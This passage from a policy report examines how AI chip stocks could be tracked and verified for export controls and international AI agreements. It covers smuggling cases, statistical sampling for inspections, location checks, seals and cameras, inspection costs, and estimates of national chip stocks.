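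They suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt. Sampling would show roughly how many chips the exemption covered. If 30 of 1,000 sampled chips had gone to exempt users, the exemption would cover about 3 per cent of the year's production, or 120,000 chips out of 4 million. Most of those users would be harmless, but one organisation could buy up their chips and build a large cluster. Small users should therefore still report resales and show inspectors any sampled chip.

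### What smuggling cases show about paper records

Nobody has tried to follow AI chips in this way, but US export controls show how reliable ordinary business records are when people have a reason to falsify them. Companies need a licence to send the most advanced US-designed chips to China, so smugglers have had to mislead somebody about where the chips are going.

The case of the TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo shows why matching shipment reports isn't enough. According to the House Select Committee, the false record was the customer's name. If TSMC and Sophgo had both reported the deliveries, their reports could have matched. The discrepancy would have appeared only when inspectors asked Sophgo to show either the dies or the products it had made from them. The diverted dies also remained useful for a long time, and Huawei was still drawing on its stock when the research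 firm SemiAnalysis forecast that the stock would run out within nine months.

In December 2025, US authorities announced that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had shut down a chip smuggling network. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in October. According to the Justice Department, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The network used false business paperwork and shipping documents, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, according to The Morung Express' *US busts China-linked AI chip smuggling ring worth $50 million*.

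The largest case of 2026 involves three people connected to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers on their instructions, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the FBI's claim that the defendants fabricated documents, concealed their real customers and used fake equipment to pass inventory audits. One defendant, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro was not charged.

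In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California technology company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). They say he misled US manufacturers about the servers' final destination. One order was for 27 servers containing H100s, at about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. If each server held eight chips, that is about $35,000 per chip. The same price gives a rough idea of the size of each case:

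| Case | Value | Approximate number of chips | False record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | 5,000 | Business paperwork and shipping documents |
| Super Micro | At least $510 million | 15,000 | Customer documents and audit inventories |
| California company | More than $300 million | 9,000 | Final destination |

*Values from the Justice Department and WTOP News. Chip numbers calculated at $35,000 each; the last two cases are allegations.*

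In these cases, as in Sophgo's, the first sale could look legitimate to the manufacturer. The false information was about who the real customer was or what would happen to the goods afterwards. An export record that ends with the first foreign buyer therefore misses the most important step, which is what happens to the goods next. Under a register, that buyer would have to either keep the chips available for inspection or name the next holder, who would have to confirm receiving them.

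The Super Micro case also suggests that audits can fail if the auditor only counts what looks like the right equipment. An auditor who authenticated each chip electronically would be much harder to fool with imitations. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A register with only quarterly stock reports might not have revealed the shipments until they were over.

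Known cases may not be representative, because the most careful smugglers are the least likely to get caught. When the US Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers in May 2026, the bill's sponsor's office said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A similar reward might help an inspectorate, since many people must have handled the forged papers in these cases.

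### How many chips have been smuggled

Estimates of the total differ widely:

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, online listings | Stock in December 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 132 listings on Chinese marketplaces |
| CNAS, total | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Public evidence and a statistical model |
| Epoch AI, documented | To the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Indictments and investigative journalism |
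| Epoch AI, total | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Documented cases plus an allowance for undetected smuggling |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that used several kinds of public evidence on AI chip smuggling to China. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the range for 2024. Its estimate from online listings is weaker, and Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

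*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, covers a longer period and measures computing power instead of counting chips, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The three cases in the previous table add up to about 29,000 chips, so most of even Epoch AI's documented total comes from other cases.

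Baker and colleagues want verification to cover the use of thousands of chips. If even Epoch AI's lowest estimate is roughly right, smugglers moved far more chips than that past existing controls. The chips probably went to many buyers, though, and no register tracked them from the factory.

#### A gap in the trade figures

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing the importing and exporting countries' records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the earlier price of $35,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100s.

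The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. Some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and Malaysian exporters may have named Hong Kong or another transit point as the destination. Epoch AI did not publish the comparison until September 2026. With a shared register, officials could have asked about particular servers within weeks.

Tracing individual chips from public records is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit, combined Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, a tiny fraction of what the trade gap suggests.

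C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States and Singapore are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips there. Nvidia's count may be accurate, but Nvidia sold the chips, so an inspectorate would want to do its own count.

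### Checking where exported chips are

Some of these diversions would be easier to notice if a chip could show roughly where it was. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be:

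**Greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2**

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 km from the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The operator could not hide a chip in China by forwarding the message to it, because forwarding takes time too.

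A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet does not reply at all. So the check can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but it can't locate a missing chip.

Locating chips by response time is also too coarse for some purposes. To show that a chip is within 100 metres of a server, its reply would have to arrive in less than a millionth of a second, and computers usually take longer than that just to process a message. This matters less for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. But a party to an AI agreement might move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same city, which would hardly change the response times.

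Even so, location checks would save inspectors a lot of work. If the checks placed 99,000 of a party's 100,000 exported chips in the right region, inspectors could begin with the other 1,000. They would still have to visit some of the 99,000 to make sure those chips were in the right building.

#### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which data-centre operators install on their servers to report the location and condition of their chips. When the tool first appeared, Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

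Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to sign up for it to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, and Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

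That is still a small share of Nvidia's chips, given the estimate of nearly 4 million shipped in 2023 alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The tool also supports cryptographic proof of identity only on the two newest chip generations, which excludes the H100s and H200s in Operation Gatekeeper.

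#### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

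In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the bill, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Reports disagree about how much the Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a congressional press release, said the March version required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) said it did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that their existing security practices could count toward compliance. In December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's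 access to AI chips* described a duty to track chips and notify the government of suspected diversion.

By Eastland's description, the Commerce Department would require exported AI chips to have a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The wording suggests that companies may be able to choose between the two. If the final rules accept inventory monitoring alone, it will matter a lot who counts the chips, because a buyer's own count could fail in the same way as the records in the smuggling cases.

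## Checking the accounts by counting and random sampling

Inspectors can check a register of a million chips by examining a random sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed sampling enough of each owner's chips that a serious violation would almost certainly show up in at least one sampled chip. Shavit wanted to detect forbidden training runs, but the same method can detect missing chips, and Baker adopts it for that purpose.

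### Inspecting the chips on the list

An inspection of a data centre that has declared 100,000 chips could go like this:

1. The operator freezes the list as it stood at a set time, such as midnight, and lets no chip leave until the inspection is over.
2. The inspectors draw identifiers at random from the frozen list and only then tell the operator which ones they have drawn.
3. The operator takes them to each of those chips.
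4. The inspectors read each chip's electronic ID, compare it with the list and look for signs of tampering.
5. The operator explains any chip it cannot produce, and the inspectors check the explanation, for example by asking the repairer to show them the chip.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it. This would give every company in the supply chain a reason to keep track of its chips.

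The fourth step matters because labels are easy to fake. In the Super Micro smuggling case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works, examine the stickers, and check the identity of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance.

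Owners who do not want inspectors in their buildings could send the chips out for inspection. Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes that owners mail them to a US trade office at short notice, so that there would not be enough time to bring a smuggled chip back from China.

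This works less well for an AI agreement, because the hidden data centre could be in the same city as the declared one. With a day's notice, an operator could fetch the chip from the hidden site and mail it. Inspectors would therefore usually have to see the chip at its declared location soon after naming it.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the chips on the list are absent. Each chip the inspectors draw then has a chance of 1 − *f* of being present. If they draw *n* chips, the chance that all of them are present is about:

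**Chance of missing every absent chip = (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1 per cent are absent, *f* is 0.01, and a sample of 100 would miss them all 37 per cent of the time. To find the sample needed for a chosen chance of detection, *p*, the inspectors set the formula equal to 1 − *p* and solve for *n*:

**n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95 per cent chance of detection when 1 per cent of the chips are missing, the formula gives −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the inspectors have to check 299 chips.

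| Share absent | Checks for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the sample size needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of chips that are missing. The formula slightly overstates this number because it allows for drawing the same chip twice, which inspectors would avoid.

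The formula does not include the size of the stock, so if 1 per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 299 works as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. But 1 per cent of 10 million is 100,000 chips, enough for a very large hidden cluster. To detect a fixed number of missing chips, such as 10,000, inspectors have to increase the sample in proportion to the stock.

CNAS applied the formula to a stock of 1 million exported chips. It calculated that if smugglers had taken 10,000 of them, about 230 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of detection. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds up to one chip in 2,000.

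If at least 1 per cent of the chips were absent, the inspectors would have at most a 5 per cent chance of finding all 299 chips in their sample present. Finding them all present does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the account is honest.

### Shavit's own figures

Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would look for fingerprints from a forbidden run, so the share that matters is the share of chips that took part in the run and kept a trace of it. For a run that lasts as long as the period between inspections, that is:

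**Share with a trace = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−rT))**

*H* is the amount of computing the run needs, *a* is the amount one chip can do in a day, *T* is the number of days, and *C* is the number of chips the owner has. The first part is the share of the owner's chips that the run uses. The second part is the chance that a chip saves at least one fingerprint in *T* days, if it saves *r* a day on average. Shavit assumes a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average, which makes the chance 95 per cent over 30 days.

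The language model PaLM needed as much computing as 987 H100s can do in 30 days. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, about 0.94 per cent of them would hold a trace. Inspectors would need about 245 checks every 30 days for a 90 per cent chance of finding one, or nearly 3,000 a year. Shavit gives these totals:

| Training run | H100s needed for 30 days | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
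|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 121 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 987 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| A projected larger model, Chinchilla-280B | 3,800 | 771 | 77,200 |

*Checks from Shavit, for 90 per cent detection within 30 days. The number of H100s is calculated from Shavit's figures.*

Sampling is good at catching large violations but not small ones. To catch a training run the size of GPT-3 among 10 million chips, inspectors would have to check almost a quarter of them every year. Shavit's guarantee also applies only to training runs that use at least twice the permitted amount of computing.

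A party might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit finds that this barely helps, because each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling. Splitting a run among several companies would help more if inspectors checked only one of them. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock.

Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 checks a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

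### When all the missing chips come from one site

The formula assumes that inspectors draw each chip from the whole list. In practice they would rather visit a few sites and check many chips at each. Suppose a party has 100 sites with 10,000 chips each and has emptied one of them, so that one per cent of its chips are missing. If inspectors visit ten sites at random and check 30 chips at each, they have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting the empty site and detecting the loss. The formula gives a 95 per cent chance of detection for the same 300 checks if they are drawn from the whole list.

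If inspectors had drawn 300 identifiers from the whole list, they would have had to visit about 95 of the 100 sites to check the chips. Three checks at each of 100 sites are much better than 30 checks at each of ten, but they require far more travel.

Repeated inspections raise the chance of finding the empty site. If inspectors choose ten sites at random from the full list every month, they have a 72 per cent chance of reaching it within a year. If they visited every site once before returning to any, they would reach it within ten months, but each operator would know after a visit that it would not be inspected again for a while. A mixture seems best, in which inspectors eventually visit every site and revisit some at short notice.

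Inspectors could also reach more sites by video. Avellar and Grunewald describe remote walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. They consider these cheaper than visits but easier to fake, possibly with AI-generated video. They suggest keeping physical inspections for risky exports and for cases where something looks wrong.

A cheat could also remove only some of a site's chips. If 30 per cent were gone, checking nine chips at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors should therefore put most of their effort into reaching many sites.

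### Honest absences

Some chips will be missing from any large stock, mostly because of repairs and bad records. If 0.4 per cent of an honest party's chips are not where the register lists them, as in the earlier ledger, a sample of 299 would include at least one absent chip about 70 per cent of the time. Inspectors who treated every absence as a violation would therefore accuse most honest parties.

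One solution is to tolerate a few absences and take a larger sample. With 1,000 checks, inspectors could raise the alarm only if eight or more chips were absent. An honest party with 0.4 per cent of its chips missing would set off the alarm about 5 per cent of the time. A party that had diverted another 1 per cent would escape detection about 3 per cent of the time. This requires more than three times as many checks.

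A fixed tolerance also gives a party room to cheat. A party with better records than average could divert chips until it had as many missing as everyone else. Inspectors would do better to investigate every missing chip, at least in the early years, and use the tolerance only to decide when to suspect the whole account.

### Chips counted twice

Suppose inspectors count every chip at one site on Monday and at another on Thursday. If the operator ships 2,000 chips from the first to the second on Tuesday, the inspectors will count those chips twice. The double count could hide a shortage of 2,000 chips elsewhere.

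Freezing both sites' lists at the same moment prevents most double counting. Each chip then belongs to one site, and inspectors at the second site leave out anything that arrives after the freeze. They can also check their results for identifiers that appear at both sites, though they may still have to rely on totals for sealed crates and for chips too damaged to respond.

Where a lorry could move chips between sites overnight, inspectors could count the chips at those sites at the same time. If an operator had 100 sites, inspectors could not send a team to all of them at once, but they could pick two or three that are close together. If the operator does not know which sites they will pick, it cannot safely move spare chips around to cover for missing ones.

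Chips in transit need their own list. Inspectors could draw a sample of identifiers from it and ask the receivers to present those chips on arrival. Baker's minimum holding period would also make it harder for an operator to claim that an absent chip had just left.

### Finding chips that are not on the list

If a data centre lists 100,000 chips but has 110,000, sampling from the list cannot reveal the extra 10,000. Baker therefore adds a separate inspection for unlisted chips.

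To find chips missing from the register, the inspectors pick a position in the building at random, such as the fifth chip in the third server of rack 212, read the chip's ID, and look for it in the register. The same sampling formula applies, but *f* is now the share of chips in the building that are not in the register. If 10,000 of the 110,000 chips are unlisted, 32 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

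The inspectors can also estimate the number of chips in a room by counting the racks, looking at how full they are, and opening a few servers to count the chips inside. A room with 1,600 racks, eight servers per rack and eight chips per server holds 102,400 chips.

An operator might keep its unlisted chips out of the server rooms. Baker considers three ways of doing so at a declared data centre:

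- It could put them in a room that is supposed to contain no chips. Inspectors would look inside, perhaps with equipment that detects chips, and could leave a camera there.
- It could build a secret room. Inspectors would check the floor plans, as at a fab, and could use cameras or microphones to detect construction work.
- It could move the chips during the inspection, from a room the inspectors have not reached to one they have finished with. Inspectors would therefore watch the exits and examine whatever comes out.

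Scher and colleagues point out that racks and cooling equipment make a large data centre obvious to anyone inside. Chips in storage are easier to hide, since they need no power or cooling and could sit in ordinary boxes.

Electricity use gives a rough check on how many chips are running. The world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which works out to nearly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Ten thousand unlisted H100s would therefore add about 7 megawatts to a site expected to use about 70. But electricity use also depends on how heavily the chips are used, and Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

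These methods work only at sites that inspectors know about. Finding undeclared sites is a different and harder task.

### Cameras and seals

A count shows where the chips were on one day. If a party removed 10,000 chips for ten weeks and the inspectors made one surprise visit a year, the visit would have only a 19 per cent chance of falling within those weeks. Cameras and seals let inspectors rely on a count for longer, because they show whether anyone could have moved the chips since.

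A seal is a numbered tag or wire that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. After checking the chips in a container, inspectors seal it and record the seal's number. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they don't have to check the chips again. The IAEA verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker.

Seals suit warehouses best, because technicians in a working data centre have to open the equipment to repair it. If a rack holds 64 chips and 3 per cent of chips fail each year, technicians would break a seal on the rack about twice a year. A seal on each eight-chip server would last about four years on average, though failures of other parts would shorten that. Inspectors would then have to recheck only the servers with broken seals, plus a sample of the rest in case someone had forged their seals.

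Cameras suit busy rooms better. They can't read chip IDs, but they can show a technician wheeling out a server that isn't in the repair log. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding cameras and controls at the perimeter if routine visits are too infrequent to catch someone moving chips. They also suggest keeping chips in fewer data centres, which would leave fewer buildings to watch. Companies could still own and use the chips.

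If a camera failed for six hours, the inspectors could no longer rely on their earlier count of that room and would have to sample it again. An operator whose cameras failed often should expect more visits.

### What the inspections would cost

Baker made a rough estimate in 2023 by comparing chip inspections with the IAEA's work. It assumes that:

- a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year;
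- the world has 2.5 billion chips that a cheat could use, far more than existed at the time;
- inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of detecting the violation in a year.

The sampling formula then gives 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. By Baker's count, the IAEA examines about 165,000 items a year, made up of 25,000 seals and an assumed 140,000 items in inventory checks. Chip inspectors would therefore do about 0.35 to 3.5 times as many checks as the IAEA.

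Baker also estimated the cost of interrupting work, assuming that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, the loss would be 0.006 per cent of it, about three times Baker's estimate for nuclear inspections. Baker stresses that these estimates are extremely rough.

The world has far fewer than 2.5 billion AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) relays another Epoch AI estimate, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 45 million by early December. The true figure is uncertain, but the January figure is clearly out of date, since Epoch AI reports that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips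 in the third quarter.

With 45 million in place of 2.5 billion, Baker's formula gives much smaller numbers:

| Missing chips to detect | Checks a year, to detect within a year | Checks a year, to detect within a month | Inspectors needed for monthly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 12,400 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 124,000 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 104,000 | 1,240,000 | 1,240 |

*Calculated with Baker's formula for 90 per cent detection and Shavit's 1,000 checks per inspector. Treats each H100-equivalent as one chip.*

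The monthly figures are more relevant, because a party could finish a large training run well before the end of the year. The inspections in the first two rows are probably feasible, but those in the third would require more than four times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021.

Newer chips are much faster than an H100, so the real number of chips is below 45 million. But a party would probably divert its fastest chips, which make up a smaller share of the list than of the total computing power. Inspectors could allow for this by giving a chip that is twice as fast twice the chance of being drawn.

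At CNAS's rates, the 124,000 checks in the middle row would cost about $62 million a year. CNAS allows $200 for each posted chip and one employee, at $300,000 a year, for every 1,000 checks. Visits would cost more. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald estimates an upper limit of about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or around $110 million for 45 million chips. That would pay for about 70 inspections a month per million chips, with larger sites visited more often. It is about 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price.

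Checking the accounts would cost little compared with the value of the chips, but the staff and access needed do not yet exist. The US export control agency carries out about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls, according to Grunewald, and has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

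## Old stock, secret factories and countries outside the agreement

Chip accounts can balance and still be incomplete. Suppose a party owns 2 million AI chips on the day an agreement begins but declares only 1.9 million. Every later shipment, repair and count could match its records, and the other 100,000 chips would never appear in them. Chips from a secret factory, or in a country that never joined, would also be missing from the accounts. Checks at declared sites can't find any of these chips, so inspectors would need other evidence.

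### Reconstructing the opening balance

Inspectors could estimate how many chips a country should have from what it made and traded before the agreement:

**Opening stock = past production + imports − exports − chips destroyed**

Fabs' test logs show how many working dies they made, and memory makers' delivery records show the maximum number of chips a packaging plant could have finished. Sales records show who bought the chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels. Foreign inspectors could check a sample of the sales records rather than all of them.

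Here is an invented country that makes its own chips and trades none. Each chip has two dies and eight HBM stacks:

| Evidence from the past five years | Chips implied |
|---|---|
| 2,100,000 good dies in the test logs | 1,050,000 |
| 8,000,000 HBM stacks delivered | 1,000,000 |
| Sales records | 960,000 |
| Declared stock of 890,000, plus 40,000 scrapped with proof | 930,000 |

Buyers received 30,000 chips that nobody has declared or provably scrapped, so inspectors would start with those buyers. According to the memory figures, there was enough memory for 40,000 more chips than the sales figures include. The difference may be failed packages, memory still in a warehouse, or chips that a government took without a recorded sale.

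The test logs also imply 50,000 more chips than the memory deliveries could have supported. The dies for these may be in storage until more memory arrives, so the opening declaration should cover loose dies and HBM as well as finished chips. In China, Huawei could build up a reserve of dies and finish the chips when it had more memory. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production, even after counting its foreign stockpiles and smuggled memory, and Huawei's foundry, SMIC, has spare capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while its baseline forecast for Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000.

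Reconstruction becomes harder as companies lose or discard old records, which is another reason for manufacturers to make theirs tamper-evident soon.

South Africa is the best-known nuclear precedent for checking a country's declaration of old stock. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then had to check whether the country's opening declaration covered all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. Inspectors studied its enrichment plant's old operating records and concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

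South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, so it had good reason to open its records. A government that planned to keep a secret stock of chips would be less helpful. Enrichment plants also leave depleted uranium behind, which investigators can measure. The nearest equivalent at a fab would be rejected dies, but most fabs have had no reason to keep those long-term.

### Current estimates of the world's chips

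Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from Epoch AI, put the world stock at 20.2 million AI chips. The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Google with about 5 million of these, or roughly a quarter of the world total. The stock breaks down as follows:

| Owner | Millions |
|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
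| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 |

*Figures from Koopmanschap and Barten.*

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit has probably risen since, because the world stock may have reached 45 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026.

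The Chinese total is less certain because of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, documented cases amounted to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million, with a central estimate of about 1.9 million. The true range is wider because the 1.2 million is also uncertain.

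The 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China is close to the figure for legal and domestic chips, so many of the smuggled chips may be among the 3.36 million in the last row.

Older chips are the hardest to locate. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia sold the A100, an AI chip from before the 2022 export controls, all over the world, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. Nvidia then designed separate models for the Chinese market, which makes its later legal sales there easier to count.

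### Could intelligence agencies count a rival's chips?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks American and Chinese intelligence agencies could probably each estimate the other country's stock of AI chips to within about 5 per cent. Greenblatt considers this accurate enough for a minimal deal between the two countries, and thinks governments could improve the estimates by proving to each other how many chips they have. Greenblatt doubts that either side will actively hide chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records should still exist.

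A critic replied that 5 per cent was plausible but hard to be confident about. Two published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by 50 per cent, and the critic doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Governments could release better figures, but China might reasonably distrust documents written by American chip companies, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones.

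The percentages are easier to compare as numbers of chips:

| Estimate | Error or range | Size in chips |
|---|---|---|
| China's stock, about 1.9 million | 5% either way | 95,000 |
| Stock of the five largest US cloud companies, about 14 million | 5% either way | 700,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025, if the lower estimate were 600,000 | The higher estimate is 50% more | 300,000 |
| Google's own TPU chips | 3.1 to 4.5 million | 1,400,000 |
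| Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1,310,000 |

*Calculated from Epoch AI's figures, except the Huawei row, whose starting figure is invented. All rows except Huawei's are in H100-equivalents. The five US companies own over 70 per cent of the world total.*

The public evidence favours the critic. Even for Google, an American company that publishes audited accounts, Epoch AI's range is far wider than 5 per cent either way. Intelligence agencies have sources that Epoch AI lacks, but their estimates would need to be several times more accurate than Epoch AI's.

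An error of 5 per cent in the American stock is 700,000 chips, more than a third of the chips China is thought to have. So Chinese negotiators would have good reason to want a more precise count than American negotiators would.

As the critic pointed out, errors matter more when an agreement makes deep cuts. Suppose China has 1.9 million chips and agrees to destroy 90 per cent of them, which should leave 190,000. If the other side has missed 95,000 chips, China will destroy 90 per cent of the 1,805,000 that were counted and keep about 275,000, 45 per cent more than agreed. Under a cap that only stopped growth, the same 95,000 chips would make a difference of 5 per cent.

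### How a hidden stock ages

A hidden stock becomes less important if everyone else keeps buying chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later, and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been nearly as large as OpenAI's total at the end of 2023, but only 6 per cent as large two years later.

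An agreement might stop this growth, however. In the table below, a party hides 100,000 chips and declares 2 million. Each year, 5 per cent of the hidden chips fail and the party can't replace them. The last column assumes, as in the earlier discussion of stored chips, that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two years:

| Years | Hidden chips still working | Compared with a declared stock growing 50% a year | Compared with a frozen declared stock | Chips that would have matched them on day one |
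|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 181,000 |
| 4 | 81,000 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 326,000 |
| 6 | 74,000 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 588,000 |

If an agreement lets rivals keep buying chips, a gap in the opening balance matters very little after a few years. If it freezes chip stocks to prevent a dangerous capability, the gap becomes more serious each year unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms. A freeze therefore needs a much more complete opening balance.

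Scher and colleagues want officials to find the big clusters before anyone can move them. On the first day, officials would send staff to the largest data centres to stop chips from leaving, and use aircraft to watch for suspicious activity. They would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents that day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Governments could also buy chips from owners who came forward, including broken chips that could be repaired.

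### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Baker writes that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the IAEA's inspections of its declared sites. The IAEA investigated Iraq's secret sites only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it powers well beyond its usual ones. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to divert uranium from a declared reactor, but it dropped the plan when bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

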